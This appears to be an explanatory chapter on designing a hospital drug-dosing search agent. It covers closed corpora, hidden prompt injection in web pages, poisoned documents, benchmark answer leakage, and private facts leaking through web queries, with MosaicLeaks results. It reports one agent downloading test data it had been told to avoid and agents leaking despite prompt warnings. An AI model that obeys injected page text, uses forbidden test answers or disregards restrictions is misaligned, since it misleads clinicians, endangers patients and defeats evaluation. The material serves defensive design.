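People still have to check what the models produce. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) used models to generate 2,784 chains of questions from documents for *MosaicLeaks*, a test of whether search agents give away private information. A model-assisted filter removed 1,023 chains, and human reviewers then removed another 760, or 43% of those the filter had passed. Vetting guidelines is a different task, but a hospital that relied on an automatic filter alone could expect it to miss many problems.

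Filtering can't settle which of two official documents should apply. If the national guideline and the manufacturer's leaflet disagree about dialysis, the committee that builds a closed collection chooses between them beforehand and has time to ask a kidney specialist, whereas an agent searching the web has to choose while the doctor waits.

### What the boundary keeps out

Anyone can write a web page, and a language model receives a page's text in the same input as its instructions. A page can therefore include sentences aimed at the agent, such as an order to recommend a certain product, perhaps hidden from human readers by its colour. If the model follows the order, the page's author controls part of what the agent does without touching the hospital's systems. An agent that opens dozens of pages gives such an author more chances than a program that reads only the top 20 results for a query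 in the doctor's own words.

The June release removes this route, because outsiders can't publish in it. But if the committee copies in a leaflet from a website, any hidden text may come with it, so staff should load the plain text and read it.

A closed collection also makes it easier to keep test answers away from the agent. If somebody posts a benchmark's questions and answers online, a web agent that finds the post can answer correctly without doing the research, and its score will overstate how well it would do on a new question. With a closed collection, the testers can find the answers and remove them, but they have to check. The researchers who gave Claude Code a command line did this when they blocked the folder that held their benchmark's answers. The hospital should likewise store its 500 test questions and the pharmacists' answers outside any folder the agent can read.

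### False documents inside the boundary

A closed corpus can still contain a false document. A committee member may mistype a dose, an employee may alter a page on purpose, or a model-written note may end up in the index. Checks on form don't catch this. Before *ScholarStack* stores a new note, a program confirms that it has the required fields and that its references lead somewhere, so a false note that meets both conditions passes. The system records separately whether anybody has checked the note's meaning.

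An agent that searches many times is more likely to come across the false page. If the page appears in any one search with probability p, and the searches are independent, the chance of meeting it in n searches is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, a single search meets the page 2% of the time and 20 searches meet it 33% of the time.

However, an agent's searches can make things worse, because each new query depends on what the agent has already read. A false page can therefore mislead later queries, which classic RAG doesn't have. Mishra and colleagues list the poisoning of an agent's memory and the spread of its errors from step to step among the severe risks of autonomous loops. For example, if a false page tells staff to ignore dialysis when dosing the anticoagulant, the agent may drop its search for the dialysis rule and never see the page that would have corrected the error.

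More searching can also turn up the true rule. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 were less likely to give up their correct answers when misleading passages made up a smaller share of what they read, so an agent that has also found four correct pages may reject the false one. The search agents in *RAG-Stress* followed planted statements more often than the commercial models did, but they couldn't search again after reading one, so the result doesn't show what they would have done with more evidence.

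The overall risk is the chance of retrieving the false page multiplied by the chance of relying on it once retrieved. In an invented example, a fixed pipeline that retrieves the page in 10% of runs and relies on it in 40% of those gives a wrong answer 4% of the time. An agent that retrieves it in 33% of runs and relies on it in 15% of those gives a wrong answer about 5% of the time. The hospital can measure both factors by planting a false rule in a copy of the release, running each system repeatedly, and counting how often the page enters E and how often the rule reaches the answer.

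If the system stored its traces, staff who find a false page in the release can run a program to list every past answer whose exposed set included that page. The hospital can then contact the doctors who received those answers.

### Queries that give away private files

An agent that can read private files may reveal their contents through its web queries, even if it never sends a file to anyone. In the tests by Gurung and colleagues, an agent searched both a company's documents and the web. Another language model played an observer who saw only the web queries, in the order the agent sent them, and not the documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. A search provider, or anyone with access to its logs, could see the same queries.

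In one example, the agent searches the web for a company's traffic growth in 2020, but finds the figure, 15%, in the company's files. It then includes "15%" in its next web query, which is about something else. Each query looks harmless alone, but an observer who sees both can guess that the company's online traffic grew by 15%. Researchers call this the mosaic effect.

The benchmark has 1,001 tasks. Each is a chain of questions in which the answer to one is needed to ask the next, and 790 chains mix private and web documents. A run counted as a leak if the observer recovered any private fact, in full or in part. These are the results for a small open model, Qwen3-4B:

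| Agent | Tasks solved | Runs with a leak | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the tasks and for privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The agent that learned only to solve tasks also learned to send more queries, and the observer had more to work with. For the privacy training, a smaller model estimated the probability P that a set of queries reveals something private. Call the newest batch of queries w and the recent queries including that batch W. The agent's penalty is the larger of

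direct = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Suppose the new batch alone has a P of 0.3, the earlier queries have 0.4, and all of them together have 0.8. The direct term is zero, but the mosaic term is 0.3, so the training penalizes the agent for what the new batch reveals when combined with the earlier queries. After this training, 16.8% of the agent's web queries named the company, compared with 42.9% before. It found web evidence about as well as the agent trained only on the tasks.

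The figures don't predict how often a deployed agent would leak. Gurung and colleagues call their set-up a stress test, because the observer sees every query for one task and the tasks force the agent to use private facts in its searches. The companies are invented, and the agent searches the fixed BrowseComp-Plus collection instead of the live web. The figures also depend on the observer. On 100 of the tasks, a better one, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained agent's runs, about twice the share the usual observer found.

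This kind of leak needs a path from the private text into a query and another from the query to an outsider. A closed corpus on the hospital's own servers removes the second path. A program that sends only the doctor's words to a search engine removes the first, because it sends the query before reading any file, though the doctor can still type a patient's name. An agent that can search both the private files and the web writes each query after reading the earlier results, so a web query can include anything the agent has read. A web search about an anticoagulant for a dialysis patient with a named rare disease, sent from the hospital's network, might be enough to identify the patient.

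Instructions are a weak defence. When Gurung and colleagues added a warning about leaks to the prompt of the untrained Qwen3-4B, 25.5% of runs still leaked. The warning seemed to make the model search the web less without making its queries more careful. The warning's effect on other models ranged from large to almost none. Queen and colleagues saw a similar failure when DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. A filter that removes every named entity from a query before sending it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Together with the privacy training, such a filter cut leaks to 1.1%, and the agent solved 52.6% of the tasks. But at the hospital, the same filter might remove the drug's name from the query.

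The assumption that a closed collection contains the agent holds only if the agent's account and network connection block access to other sources, regardless of the prompt.

### Searching inside first and outside second

Some systems keep a closed collection and still let the agent leave it. *ScholarStack* includes a version for questions that its own collection may not cover:

1. The agent looks through the catalogue of a frozen collection of about 1,750 papers and gets up to ten candidates.
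2. It reads the notes on one to five of them.
3. It searches the web and a scholarly index over several rounds, using names and relationships it learned from the notes. The frozen collection stays as it was.
4. It recommends about five papers, which needn't belong to the collection.

On 89 of the open-ended questions from Hu and colleagues' SAGE, this agent scored an F1 of 0.141, compared with 0.128 for one that had the same local papers as plain text. Both scores are low. Both agents searched locally first, so the result doesn't show whether doing so is better than going straight to the web.

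Searching the local files first helps the hospital's agent write better outside queries, because it learns the drug's generic name and the term "creatinine clearance" from the June release. But the same order creates the leak described above if the local files are private, which is why OpenAI suggests doing the web research first when the data is sensitive. The hospital can get the better queries without the leak if the local stage contains only guidelines. The agent reads the release, searches outside, and loses its outside access before it opens the patient's record.

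The system also has to record every crossing. For each outside search, the log should contain the exact query, the time, the local passages that were in the model's input, and a copy of everything that came back. If S is the set of saved outside text, then

E ⊆ C_v ∪ S

and the safety officer can tell which side of the boundary each passage came from. The doctor should see this too, for example as separate headings for the hospital's rule and for what the agent found elsewhere.

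The designer has to decide when to search outside the release. If the agent did so only when the release had no answer, it would never find the August warning, because the release does have an answer, which is out of date. Instead, for every dosing question, a program rather than the model can send the regulator's website a fixed query made up of the drug's name and the date of the release. The program takes the name from a list of drugs, so the query contains nothing from a patient's record. The model can still search freely inside the release, where no outsider sees its queries.

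This check finds only what somebody thought to look for. For an unusual question, the agent would have to write its own queries to outside sources, without access to the patient's record.

*From Crawled to Published* proposes another mixture, in which publishers run their own search servers and a directory stores only a summary and an address for each source. The agent uses the directory to find relevant sources, then queries their servers directly. A hospital could use this arrangement to approve a list of publishers without copying their documents. The hospital would get their latest text but would no longer have a fixed version, so the officer would again need saved copies. Each passage carries its source and date, but Chen, Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet verifies this information.

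Only the committee should add useful outside pages to the collection. If the agent could add them itself, a hostile page that it accepted once could turn up in any later search. The committee can find candidates for the next release in the log of crossings, along with the questions that the agent couldn't answer from the current one.
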